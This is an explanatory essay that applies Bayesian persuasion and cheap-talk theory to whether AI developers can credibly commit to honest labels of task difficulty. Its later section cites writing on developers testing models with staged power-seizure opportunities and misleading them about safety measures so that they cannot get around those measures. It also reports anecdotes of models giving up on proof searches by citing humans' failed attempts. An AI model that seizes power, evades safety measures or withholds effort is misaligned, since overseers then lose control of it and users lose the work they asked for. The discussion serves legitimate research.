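# Can a developer commit to telling AI systems the truth about how hard a task is?

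## What commitment means when a developer describes a task's difficulty

In the economics of communication, commitment means choosing in advance what one will say in each possible situation, with no way to change that choice after learning which situation has arisen. A school commits in this sense when it fixes a grading policy before it has seen the year's students. The companies and researchers who set tasks for AI systems often know more than the systems do about how hard a task is, and what they tell a system can determine whether it keeps working or gives up. Economists have shown how an informed party can keep another party working by choosing carefully what to disclose, but their strongest results assume that the informed party has committed to a disclosure rule that the other party knows. It is much less clear whether an AI developer can do that. The developer usually writes the prompt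 after looking at the task, and the system receives one statement about one task, without the rule (if there is one) that produced it.

### What the developer knows and what the agent decides

Here, the developer is the party that knows something about a task's difficulty and chooses what to say about it, and the agent is the AI system that decides how long to work. The developer's knowledge may be a pass rate (the share of earlier attempts at this task, or at similar ones, that succeeded), a record of an existing solution, or the opinion of experts. Any of these can be wrong. After a model had attempted the ten mathematical problems in the First Proof challenge, OpenAI (2026) judged from experts' feedback that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought the proof for problem 2 was likely to be correct too, but later changed its mind. "Difficulty"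 therefore has to mean the developer's best estimate of difficulty. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) defines the unknown state of the world as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could make, so its model also covers a sender with imperfect knowledge.

Effort is the computation, elapsed time and steps, such as tool calls, that an agent uses before it finishes or stops. An agent can give up without refusing, by returning a partial result or explaining why the problem is hard. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid looking for a new proof by citing humans' failed attempts, though this evidence is anecdotal. In the same article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says a problem's reputation for being hard can be self-fulfilling among humans, because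 experts and students then spend less time on it. Instructions don't determine the amount of effort either. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* told a model to assume that a proof exists and to spend at least eight hours before giving up, but the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

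If the developer and the agent wanted the same thing, the developer could simply tell the agent what it knows. Their interests can differ because effort has different downsides for each. An agent's "interests" here are just the objective that its training and instructions have given it. That objective may count long fruitless runs as a loss, or may give the agent one budget to spread over many tasks. A developer may value a single proof of a famous conjecture more than a great many wasted runs, and it may learn something about its model even from the failures. The conflict can also run the other way, when the developer pays for the computation and wants the agent to stop sooner. The first case, in which the informed party (here, the developer) always wants more effort than the facts justify, has received the most attention in theory.

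### Disclosure policies, beliefs and obedience

A difficulty label is any statement to the agent about how hard a task is or whether the agent can solve it. A disclosure policy is a rule that gives, for each level of difficulty, the probability that the developer will send each label. "Always tell the truth" and "always say the task is within reach" are both disclosure policies.

An agent that knows the policy and sees a label can work out what the label is worth. It starts from a prior, its probability before any label that the task is within reach, and arrives at a posterior by Bayes' rule:

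P(within reach | label) = P(label | within reach) × P(within reach) / P(label)

The posteriors a policy produces must average to the prior when each is weighted by how often its label comes up. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only restriction: for any distribution of posteriors with that average, some policy produces it. The developer therefore cannot use a label that makes the agent more hopeful without also using one that makes it less hopeful.

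A labeling policy satisfies obedience if an agent that understands the policy does best by acting as each label suggests. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a bank depositor who loses 1 by staying with an insolvent bank, gains a smaller amount by staying with a solvent one, and gets 0 by running. A regulator who wants the depositor to stay can recommend staying in all good states and some bad ones. If the regulator recommends it in bad states too often, a depositor who knows the rule does better by ignoring the recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that whatever a sender can achieve with any policy, it can also achieve with one whose labels are recommended actions that the receiver follows. So two labels are enough for an agent that can either persist or stop.

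In the Bayesian persuasion model, the developer chooses a disclosure policy and the agent observes that choice. The policy then generates a label from the task's actual difficulty, and the agent updates its beliefs correctly and acts. The basic model has one label and one decision, while versions in which the developer discloses over time have more of each.

### The running example

Suppose a task is within reach with probability 0.3. The agent gets +1 for persisting on a task within reach, −1 for persisting on one out of reach, and 0 for stopping. If it believes the task is within reach with probability p, its expected payoff from persisting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it persists only if p is at least 1/2. The developer wants the agent to persist on every task. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same prior and threshold in their example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor always wants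 a conviction, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

Without a difficulty label, persisting has an expected value of −0.4, so the agent always stops. If the developer always tells the truth, the agent persists on exactly the tasks within its reach, which are 30% of all tasks.

The developer can do better with a policy that shades the truth in a known proportion. Let it say "within reach" on every task that is within reach, and also on a fraction r of the tasks that are not. Obedience requires that persisting after this label pays on average:

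0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × r ≥ 0, so r ≤ 3/7

When r = 3/7, the developer says "within reach" for every task that is within reach and for 3/7 of those that aren't. Out of 1,000 tasks, 300 are within reach and get the label, 300 of the other 700 also get it, and 400 are labelled "out of reach". An agent that sees "within reach" knows that half of such tasks are out of reach, so it is indifferent between persisting and giving up. By assumption, an indifferent agent does what the developer prefers, so it persists on all 600 tasks, or 0.6 of the total. No policy can make the agent persist more often. It persists only if its posterior probability that the task is within reach is at least 1/2, and its posteriors must average 0.3 across all tasks, so it can persist on at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 of them.

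Other values of r show how the result depends on the rate of mislabelling. In each row the agent knows r.

| Share of out-of-reach tasks labelled "within reach" (r) | Agent's posterior after "within reach" | Share of all tasks on which the agent persists | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full truth) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 3/7 (best for the developer) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
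| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (the label on every task) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Under the best policy, the agent's average payoff is 0, the same as if it had heard nothing, so the whole benefit of the communication goes to the developer. The label "out of reach" is always true, so the agent never abandons a task it could have done. The only mislabelled tasks are those described as achievable when they are out of reach.

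Whether the policy is honest depends on how the label is read. In plain English, "within reach" is false in half of its uses, but an agent that knows the policy correctly takes it to mean "the odds are even". In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the choice of policy gives the labels their meaning, so the agent is never deceived, and a developer could get the same 0.6 by sending the words "even odds". Promising to tell the truth is still different from promising to follow the best policy, and the two promises produce different results. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, separate them by supposing that the law forbids the prosecutor to randomise. He then reveals everything and obtains a conviction 30 percent of the time, which is half of what he could get with randomisation but more than he could get with no commitment.

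### The same developer without commitment

If the commitment is removed and nothing else changes, the developer looks at the task first and then says whatever serves its own interests. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender chooses after learning the facts and gives up nothing to send, and that the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the founding analysis.

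In the running example the developer wants the agent to persist however hard the task is, so if "within reach" made the agent persist, the developer would say it on every task. The label would then carry no information, the agent's posterior would stay at 0.3, and the agent would stop. Using different labels does not help. If two labels led to different chances of persistence, the developer would always send the one with the higher chance, so all the labels in use must lead to the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the agent would have to assign a probability of at least 1/2 to "within reach" after every label, but then its posteriors could not average 0.3. Labels might still shift the agent's belief, to 0.2 on some tasks and 0.4 on others, but they cannot change what it does. Persistence falls to 0, which Kamenica and Lin give as the only possible outcome.

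Here the developer does worse because it is free to choose what to send after seeing the task. It would like to send the label on 3/7 of the hopeless tasks and have the agent rely on it. But once it has a hopeless task, it has no reason to send anything else, so an agent that understands this ignores the label. Commitment is worth 0.6 to the developer, which gets 0.6 with it and 0 without it. A commitment just to tell the truth would be worth 0.3.

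The collapse to 0 comes from the extreme conflict of interest in the example, and cheap talk does not always fail so badly. Crawford and Sobel study a sender who wants something somewhat different from what the receiver wants. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the reports can be more informative the closer the two parties' preferences are. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, derives the ranges for a simple case that can be restated in hours of work. Suppose the agent's ideal length of work on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours, the developer always wants one hour more, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. If the agent believed exact figures, the developer would add an hour to each. The developer can therefore credibly use at most two labels, "short" for tasks under 3 hours,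 after which the agent works 1.5 hours, and "long" for the rest, after which it works 6.5. For a task of exactly 3 hours, the developer would like 4 hours of work, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. A gap of less than 50 minutes between the two parties' ideals would leave room for a third label, and a gap of two and a half hours or more would rule out informative labels.

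Even without commitment, a developer whose preferences don't depend on a task's difficulty can sometimes communicate credibly about it. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that such a sender gains credibility by degrading the information that serves its own interest. Wolitzky works through a small example of theirs that can also be read in terms of tasks. Half of all tasks yield to a quick method and half to a slow one. The agent tries a method only if it is at least 3/4 sure that the method is right. The developer values a slow attempt at 2, a quick one at 1 and stopping at 0. Suppose the developer says "slow" on all the slow tasks and on a third of the quick ones. After hearing "slow", the agent is exactly 3/4 sure, so it is indifferent between trying the slow method and stopping, and can toss a coin to decide. The label "slow" is then worth 1 to the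 developer on average, the same as "quick", so the developer has no motive to misuse either. With commitment, the agent could follow every "slow" label and the developer would average 5/3, well above the 1 it can get without commitment.

Kamenica and Lin measure how often commitment helps by drawing the sender's and receiver's preferences at random. With two actions and many possible states, commitment has no value in about a quarter of cases. The preferences of actual developers and agents are not random draws, so this figure doesn't predict how often commitment would help them, but it does show that the running example is not a rare exception. Kamenica and Lin also prove that, for almost all preferences, commitment is valuable exactly when a committed sender would want to randomise. A developer whose best policy is to give each level of difficulty one fixed label would therefore do as well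 without commitment, while one that would like to mislabel a known fraction of tasks needs it.

### What a commitment device has to do

A commitment device is anything that binds the developer to its policy. For the 0.6 of the running example to be available, the device has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer fixes the rule before it knows the difficulty of the task.
2. The agent knows the rule.
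3. The developer cannot break the rule, or else somebody notices a breach and the breach costs the developer more than it gains.

The timing of the commitment matters because the developer's preferences over labels change once it looks at the task's difficulty. Before looking, it prefers the 3/7 rule to any other. Afterwards, if the task is hopeless, it prefers to send the hopeful label with certainty. A developer with pass rates on file has in one sense already looked, but it may still be able to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for senders who cannot avoid learning everything but can still commit to a random disclosure rule, and they mention schools that grade coarsely and agencies that rate hospitals. The developer must set the rule before it makes its choice about this particular task, and must not be able to revise the rule or its random draws later. If a developer privately redrew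 once whenever it drew "out of reach", it would send the hopeful label on 33/49 of the hopeless tasks, about two thirds. An agent that knew this would give a task labeled "within reach" a 0.39 probability of being so, and would stop.

A developer could bind itself perfectly to a rule without any agent learning of it. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, point out that the receiver in Bayesian persuasion must know both the prior and the sender's rule accurately to respond as the theory assumes. In the running example, if the developer keeps strictly to a rate of 3/7 but the agent believes the rate is 1/2, the agent stops on every task. It also stops on every task if it knows the rate but believes the prior is 0.2 instead of 0.3. A prudent developer would therefore leave some margin by setting a lower rate. At a rate of 0.3, the agent persists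 on 0.51 of tasks, and it still does so if it overestimates the rate by a fair amount. If the agent instead takes every label as the plain truth, it persists whenever it hears "within reach", so the developer can get it to persist on all tasks by saying so every time. That is deception, and the theory of persuasion doesn't support it, because the theory assumes the agent's beliefs are correct.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) describes two traditional extremes, one in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie and one in which lying has no consequences for the sender, and studies the cases in between, where the sender can lie but is worse off for it. To deter the developer from breaking its commitment, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed what the extra persistence is worth. The random rule that earns 0.6 makes a breach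 hard to detect. The rule itself prescribes a hopeful label for a hopeless task 3/7 of the time, so one such label is no evidence of a breach, and only the frequency of these labels can reveal one. In 100 tasks of which 70 are out of reach, the rule produces 30 such labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. A developer that sent 35 would therefore pass for one that had kept its word, even though 35 out of 70 is a rate of 1/2, and an agent that knew the developer was using that rate would no longer persist.

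A plain promise to tell the truth is easier to check, because one proven falsehood breaks it. But a falsehood cannot always be proven. An agent's failure at a task does not prove that the task was beyond its abilities, and OpenAI's change of mind about problem 2 shows that an honest developer can mislabel a task by mistake.

Some human institutions meet all three conditions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest example is the randomised clinical trial. Major medical journals will consider a trial only if researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling any subjects. The design precedes the results, readers can look it up, and a departure from it invalidates the study, whereas no such registry records what a developer writes in a prompt.

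These conditions apply to statements made without evidence. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, divide the usual commitment assumption differently: the receiver knows what investigation the sender made, the sender discloses everything it found, and the sender cannot fabricate or misreport results. They then drop the first two parts and keep only the ban on fabrication. Their sender runs a number of experiments that the receiver cannot observe and shows only the results it likes. It can still do as well as a fully committed sender if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response unwelcome enough to deter deviations. The second condition always holds when the sender wants the same thing in every state. A developer that could show the agent authentic logs of earlier attempts might therefore need much less commitment than one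 that can only say "this is within reach".

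## What the results on difficulty disclosure assume

In the running example, the developer sends one label and the agent makes one decision. On a long task, the agent repeatedly decides whether to continue, and the developer can send it new information at any point. A developer that can spread its disclosures over time can get more work out of an agent than one that discloses only at the start. But it will also be tempted to break its policy more often, so its commitment has to cover more situations.

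### Moving the goalposts

Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the Goalposts*, study an agent working on a task whose difficulty is how long it takes to complete. The principal (here, the developer) knows this length from the start, while the agent relies on what the principal discloses along the way. The principal does best by first disclosing information that makes the agent optimistic enough to start, because it thinks the task is likely to be easy. If the task is hard, the principal says so only once the agent has worked long enough that finishing is worthwhile. The agent then completes a hard task that it would have refused had it known the difficulty at the outset.

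In economics, a mechanism is a rule that its designer fixes in advance and the other party takes into account. A toy example shows why a disclosure rule needs to be fixed in advance. The agent receives a reward of 4 if the task is complete when it stops, and it loses 1 for each unit of work. An easy task takes 2 units and a hard one takes 6. The agent can find out whether the task is complete only by stopping, and it cannot resume afterwards. The developer knows how long the task is and wants the agent to do as much work as possible.

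Doing an easy task is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to the agent, and doing a hard one is worth 4 − 6 = −2. An agent that hears "hard" at the start therefore refuses. It would also quit if it heard this after 1 unit of work, because 5 units would remain for a reward of 4. After 2 units, the remaining 4 units of work equal the reward, so the agent is indifferent and, by the same convention as before, does what the developer prefers. The agent compares only the remaining work with the reward and ignores the 2 units it has already done, which it cannot get back, so it is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

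An agent that knows the rule can foresee all of this when it decides whether to start. If it believes the task is easy with probability p, then starting is worth

p × 2 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 4p − 2

to it, which is at least 0 only when p is at least 1/2. This is the threshold of the running example again, so the same opening rule works. Suppose that 300 tasks in 1,000 are easy. The developer says "probably easy" on all of those and on 3/7 of the hard ones, which makes 600 tasks, and the agent starts on each with even odds. After 2 units the developer announces which tasks are finished. The agent stops on the 300 easy tasks and works 4 more units on each of the 300 hard ones, for a total of 300 × 2 + 300 × 6 = 2,400 units.

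No other rule does better in this toy case. The agent gains at most 2 on each easy task and loses at least 2 on each hard task it completes, so it will not knowingly follow a rule that has it complete more than 300 hard tasks. It therefore completes at most 600 tasks in total, for rewards worth at most 2,400 units of work.

### Two moments at which the developer would rather break the rule

At the start, the rule requires the developer to label 400 of the hard tasks "hard" and lose all work on them. When the developer faces one of these tasks, it would get 6 units by calling the task easy. But if it did so every time, the label would carry no information, as in the running example, and the agent would refuse everything.

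After 2 units of work on an easy task, the rule tells the developer to announce that the task is finished. The developer would rather say that 4 units remain, because an agent that believed this would do them. But if the agent expects the developer to say that 4 units remain on every task, it learns nothing from the announcement and still sees a 50% chance that the task is finished. Stopping is then worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 to the agent and continuing is worth 0, so it stops. This does no harm on easy tasks, but the agent now leaves every hard task unfinished.

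| What binds the developer | Tasks started | Hard tasks completed | Total units of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth after 2 units, but no rule for the opening label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth at the start on every task | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| The 3/7 rule for the opening label only | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| The 3/7 rule at the start and truth after 2 units | 600 | 300 | 2,400 |

The figures are for 1,000 tasks, 300 of which are easy. If the agent had initially thought a task was at least as likely to be easy as hard, it would have started without encouragement, and the developer would have needed only the promise about unit 2.

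The strength of the temptation at unit 2 depends on what the developer wants. The toy developer values work for its own sake. A developer that wants solved problems and pays for the computation would truthfully report a finished task to save money and an unfinished one to get it solved, so the agent could believe both reports without any promise. The same developer would still want to call a hard task easy at the start if a solution were worth more to it than the 6 units. So for many developers of AI systems, the opening label is probably harder to make credible than the report at unit 2.

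It also matters whether the agent can tell when it has finished. If a proof checker or a set of tests shows this, then after 2 units without success the agent knows that the task is hard, and the developer has nothing left to announce or misreport. The developer needs a promise at unit 2 for tasks like a long informal proof, where the agent may be unable to judge its own work. With more than two lengths of task, however, a version of the opening temptation returns later. If some tasks took 10 units, the developer would like to tell the agent after 2 units that 4 remain, when 8 do, and then say that more remain once those are done.

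A known rule can even get an agent to work past the point of completion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, the hard ones take 5 units instead of 6, and the developer says nothing until unit 3, then tells the truth. Stopping at unit 2 is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 to the agent. If it works one more unit, it will learn whether it is done, and will have 2 units left if it isn't. Continuing is therefore worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 − 1 = 2, so the agent is willing to go on, although the third unit is wasted on easy tasks. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, describes Ely and Szydlowski's principal as withholding information to keep the agent working on a task the principal knows is complete.

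Silence has a similar effect when the principal can also pay for performance. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) let the principal choose both the agent's incentives and its feedback, when the only measure of performance is all-or-nothing. In their solution, the agent starts by working without a break and gets no feedback. The solution ends with a phase of full transparency, in which the agent stops as soon as it reaches the performance threshold. The agent works through the silence because it knows the transparent phase will come, so a principal that prolonged the silence at will would undermine that reason to work.

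### When one early label is enough

In Liu's own model, the agent is uncertain how much the task is worth to it. His example is a principal investigator who knows more than a postdoctoral researcher about a project's prospects. Each hour of work reduces the agent's payoff by the same amount, and the agent works until it completes the task or gives up for good. Completion arrives at random at a constant rate. Both parties see when the task is complete, so the principal cannot keep the agent working after that. The principal earns a bonus on completion whether the agent's reward is high or low, so it wants the agent to work on both kinds of task. An informed agent would want to work only on the high-value ones.

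Liu assumes the principal has the full commitment power of the Bayesian persuasion model, extended over time. She can bind herself to any rule about how and when to disclose, and can disclose as often as she likes. Liu then asks when such a principal would do more than send a single early message.

When high-value and low-value tasks take equally long on average, his answer depends on how patient the principal is relative to the agent. If she is at least as patient, one message at the start is optimal among all policies, and it is the same mixture of truth and exaggeration as in the running example. If she is less patient, the best policy is to say nothing for as long as the agent will tolerate it and then tell the whole truth.

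Some numbers show how the two policies compare. Suppose that working a high-value task to the end is worth 1 to the agent and working a low-value one to the end is worth −1, with a probability of 0.3 that the value is high. The average task takes 10 hours, and the agent discounts later costs and rewards at 2% an hour. The opening-label policy gets the agent to work to the end on 3/7 of the low-value tasks. Alternatively, the developer can let the agent start on every task and tell it the truth after a delay. Under Liu's formula, an agent that plans to abandon a low-value task after t hours loses a fraction 1 − e^(−0.12t) of what it would lose by working to the end, where 0.12 is the discount rate of 0.02 plus the completion rate of 0.1. The longest delay it will accept makes the expected loss equal to the expected gain:

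0.3 × 1 = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.12t)), so 1 − e^(−0.12t) = 3/7 and t ≈ 4.7 hours

The fraction 3/7 appears again because the agent has the same expected gain of 0.3 to lose under both policies. The developer can use up that gain by having the agent complete 3/7 of the low-value tasks, or by having it work on all of them for the first 4.7 hours. A developer that also discounts at 2% an hour values the two policies equally. If it discounts at 6%, the delay brings it 53% of what it would get from completing all the low-value tasks, compared with 43% from the opening label, because the work comes earlier. If it does not discount, the delay brings only 37%. High-value tasks don't affect the comparison, since the agent completes them under both policies.

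Liu remarks that economists usually assume the principal is the more patient party, though an investigator facing a promotion review may be in more of a hurry than a newly arrived researcher. A developer with a launch date might also be in more of a hurry. Liu's results also cover tasks with more than two possible values. For these tasks, an impatient principal's policy is a series of cutoffs. At each moment she says whether the value is above or below the current cutoff, and she has a promise to keep at every one.

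The two policies require different promises. With the opening label, the developer has to label 4/7 of the low-value tasks truthfully at the start and has no promises to keep after that. With the delay, it makes no statement at the start that it could falsify, but after 4.7 hours it has to tell the agent to abandon a task that the developer would like it to continue. Liu concludes that where a single early message is optimal, the principal doesn't need full commitment to a whole sequence of messages. The principal still has to keep to the rule for the first message.

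### When silence becomes discouraging

The result changes if high-value tasks also tend to finish sooner. The agent then becomes more pessimistic the longer it works without success, because slow progress suggests that the task is low-value. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, half high-value and half low-value, and that high-value tasks finish at a rate of 0.3 an hour and low-value ones at 0.1. After 5 hours, about 112 high-value and 303 low-value tasks remain unfinished, so the agent's probability that an unfinished task is high-value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. An agent that needs a probability of at least 0.5 to continue would already have stopped.

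Liu shows that the principal always gains from later disclosures in this case, however patient she is. If she is at least as patient as the agent, she reveals low-value tasks at random moments, at a rate equal to the difference between the two completion rates. In the example that means calling off low-value tasks at 0.2 an hour. After 5 hours about 112 tasks of each kind remain, and the agent's probability is still 0.5. Hearing nothing now keeps the agent going, because it knows the developer might have called the task off and has not done so. (If the agent starts out too pessimistic even for this, the principal adds an opening message like the one in the running example.)

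If high-value tasks instead take longer on average, the agent grows more optimistic about a task's value the longer it remains unfinished. The earlier result then applies unchanged, and a patient principal needs only the one early message.

The policy of calling off tasks at random requires the most commitment of any policy described so far. The developer must be ready at every moment to end a run it would prefer to continue, and must do so at a rate the agent knows. An agent that suspected the developer of skipping these disclosures would go back to treating a long unsuccessful run as bad news. It would also be hard to check whether the developer was following the rule, because the rule permits a long silence on any one task. This matters for AI systems because a lack of progress often reveals that a task is difficult. In such cases, Liu's results do not support replacing a rule about later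 statements with one well-chosen statement in a prompt.

### What Liu offers as a source of commitment

Liu suggests that organizations could hold a principal to her rule formally through contracts, for example with an external evaluator reviewing them, or informally through reputation. The principal can also use existing instruments whose results she cannot hide. In Liu's laboratory example, the investigator controls exclusive data sets and decides which to give the researcher and when. Once the researcher has a data set, everybody sees the results of the test runs.

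An external evaluator could detect that a developer overuses a label, even if each use seems reasonable on its own, by comparing the developer's labels with its records across many tasks. Liu mentions contracts and reputation in a footnote to justify his assumption, but does not model how either would arise or how strong it would have to be.

The instruments are more limited, since they prevent the principal from making a false report but not from delaying it. A developer might give an agent a test suite that reveals whether an approach can work. The developer could not then misstate the result, but it could still withhold the test suite on exactly those tasks where the result would make the agent stop. If the policy relies on disclosure after 4.7 hours, the agent needs a reason to believe that the test suite will arrive by then.

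### Promises that cover only the current message

Some economists assume that the principal can bind herself to the message she is about to send but not to later ones. In *Paying with information* (Kaya 2023), the principal is the founder of a start-up with an uncertain project. She has little cash, and she retains and motivates an agent by promising future payments and information. The agent's effort advances production one step at a time. Each step lets the founder gather new information, and she decides how much to gather as the project proceeds. In one of the two possible outcomes, learning is immediate and the agent's pay is low.

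Liu says Kaya's model differs from his own because Kaya's principal can commit to any signal structure within a period, but not to a sequence of signals over time. He groups the 2020 model of Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov with Kaya's. In the 2020 model, news relevant to the decision also arrives from outside, and the principal cannot control it.

For a developer, this kind of commitment would mean choosing a check on the agent's work before looking at the state of the particular task, then letting the agent see the result. In the toy case where hard tasks take 6 units, this is enough. After 2 units the agent will stop unless it learns something, and a truthful check keeps it working on the hard tasks. The developer therefore wants to run the check at that point and doesn't have to promise it in advance.

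With hard tasks of 5 units, the plan of staying silent until unit 3 fails under the same assumption. By unit 3 the agent is already willing to do the last 2 units without being sure that the task needs them, because stopping is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 and continuing is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The developer therefore has no reason to run the check. The agent can foresee this at unit 2, so it stops there. But the developer loses nothing, because a different rule applied at unit 2 gives the same average that silence until unit 3 would have produced, 4 units per task. Under this rule, the developer announces "finished" on two thirds of the finished tasks and "carry on" on all other tasks. After "carry on", the agent thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the task is already done, is indifferent between stopping and working 3 more units, and continues.

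Liu's impatient principal has more reason to break its promise. When the 4.7 hours are up, the agent still assigns probability 0.3 to the task having high value. The developer would now like to replace the full truth with the mixture of truth and exaggeration from the running example, which keeps the agent at work on 60% of the remaining tasks instead of 30%. But that mixture gives the agent no expected gain to make up for the hours it has already worked, so an agent that expects the switch never starts. If nothing else holds the developer to its promise, it has to fall back on the opening label. For the developer that discounts at 6%, this reduces the yield from low-value tasks from 53% of the maximum to 43%, so the promise about the future was worth 10 percentage points.

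### Costly information in place of promises

An agent may have reason to expect useful information later even if the developer has not promised any. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, study this possibility in a model where information takes time to produce. Their sender wants the receiver to choose one of two actions whatever the facts are, as the developer does in the running example. At each moment she can run a small experiment, which takes effort from both of them, and both see the experiment and its result. The receiver can stop listening and act at any time. The sender cannot commit to any future experiment.

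In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can run any experiment instantly and for free before the receiver can act. Che and colleagues attribute her full commitment power to this assumption. If experiments take time, she controls only the current one. For example, a salesperson cannot commit to the demonstrations she will give in ten minutes, and the customer may leave before then.

Persuasion can then fail completely. If the receiver expects little from future experiments, he acts immediately on his current beliefs. Because the sender may have only a moment left, the sender tries for a quick success with an experiment that reveals very little. Such experiments are not worth waiting for, so the receiver's low expectations are correct. In the running example, the agent would stop immediately and the developer would get 0.

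The same model also has outcomes in which persuasion succeeds. Suppose the receiver expects the sender to provide enough information to make listening worthwhile. If she pauses, he waits for her to resume a moment later instead of acting in her favour. She gains nothing by holding back, so she keeps experimenting, and his expectation is also correct. As the cost of information shrinks towards zero, Che and colleagues find outcomes across the whole range from close to full disclosure to close to the best the sender could do with full commitment. In the running example, the developer could get anything from about 0.3 to about 0.6.

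This works only if listening to the label lowers the agent's payoff very little. Under the 3/7 rule the agent gains nothing on average from listening, so it would not listen if doing so lowered its payoff even slightly. If listening lowered its payoff by 0.03 per task, the developer would have to make the labels accurate enough for the agent to gain at least that much from them. The developer could then mislabel at most 0.27/0.7, or about 39%, of the hopeless tasks, and the agent would persist on 57% of all tasks instead of 60%.

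The sender's strategy at each moment depends on how close the receiver is to being convinced. When he is close, she looks for a fatal flaw, and his confidence rises gradually as long as she finds none. A developer would do this by running a series of checks for known obstacles in front of an agent that was almost ready to persist. When the receiver is very doubtful, she tries a test that would convince him immediately but will probably fail, and his confidence falls while he waits for it to succeed. In between, she can combine the two so that his belief stays constant until there is a conclusive result.

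These outcomes depend on two conditions that may not hold when a developer writes a prompt. First, the sender and receiver learn the results together and always hold the same belief, whereas a developer with pass rates on file already knows more than the agent. Second, the receiver must expect the information to keep coming. The model's assumptions don't determine whether he will, since they are consistent with persuasion either failing or succeeding. Che and colleagues contrast this with a model of regulatory approval by Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in which the sender cannot pause her experiments without abandoning the project. The regulator can force her to keep experimenting, and even without commitment there is a single outcome, the best one for the receiver. Che and colleagues argue that this model would also have many outcomes if the sender could pause and resume later.

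## The view that developers cannot commit

Every encouraging result so far relies on something that holds the developer to its rule or gives it a motive to keep disclosing. A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still deny that a developer writing a prompt has any such constraint or motive.

### Reasons for an agent to doubt a label

A developer usually looks at the task and checks a pass rate or asks an expert before writing a sentence about the task's difficulty. Even a developer with a rule can edit the sentence before sending it, and the agent sees only the final version.

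The agent might look for evidence of the developer's habits, but the developer also supplies most of that evidence. In *Being honest with AIs*, a Redwood Research essay, Lukas Finnveden asks how people could make believable offers to AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He thinks such systems would have good reason to distrust people, because humans have so much control over their memories and sensory inputs. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a research note that builds on his proposal, adds that developers have in one way or another selected all the information a model has ever seen. If a developer announces a disclosure policy, the announcement reaches the agent by the same route as the labels, so the agent has the same reasons to doubt it. Forethought notes that developers can't hide everything from a general-purpose model,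 because one that knew little about the world wouldn't be of much use. But a model could understand the world well and still know little about how one company writes its prompts.

Developers also tell models things that are untrue, often for good reasons. Finnveden lists four:

- They may train models on false information about dangerous topics, such as weapons, to make misuse harder.
- They may mislead models about safety measures, so that the models can't easily get around them.
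- They may stage opportunities to seize power, to see whether a model takes them.
- They may put models in all sorts of strange situations to learn how their behaviour generalises, which he calls behavioural science.

Finnveden thinks the first three do relatively little harm to credibility, because they look so different from an honest negotiation. Behavioural science is a bigger problem, because a system that expects an endless variety of made-up situations may doubt any situation it finds itself in. Difficulty labels are probably more exposed to this problem than negotiations, since a test of persistence might consist of an impossible task and a sentence calling it solvable, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary prompt.

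People other than the developer also write to the agent. Forethought says that, by default, a model can't tell whether it is dealing with the company that made it or with an outsider pretending to be that company. A user or an operator (a business that builds a product on the model) who wants more work out of an agent can call any task easy. Forethought also points out that no laws prevent people from defrauding AI systems and that few norms govern how people treat them. A human contractor misled about a job could sue. The contracts that Liu suggests as a source of commitment would need a human or an organisation to enforce them on the agent's behalf.

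Finnveden and Forethought describe the default situation, and both propose remedies, including public honesty policies and honesty tags. They mainly discuss deals in which a model might give up something it values. Less is at stake with a difficulty label, and the agent can partly check it by working on the task, though this uses some of the effort the label was meant to guide. Their arguments show that an agent shouldn't take a label at face value, but not that labels are worthless. A label's value depends on the developer's goals and how often the developer is bound to tell the truth.

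### What a label can convey when nothing binds the developer

Suppose the sceptic is right and the developer can say whatever it likes. In the running example, it wants the agent to persist on every task, so its labels can't affect what the agent does. They can if the developer pays for the computation and doesn't want to waste it. Suppose a failed run is worth paying for on only a share s of the out-of-reach tasks, because only those failures would teach the developer something about its model. Suppose also that the agent can't tell which tasks these are. The developer will then label those tasks and all the achievable ones "within reach". It will label the rest "out of reach", because it wants the agent to stop on them.

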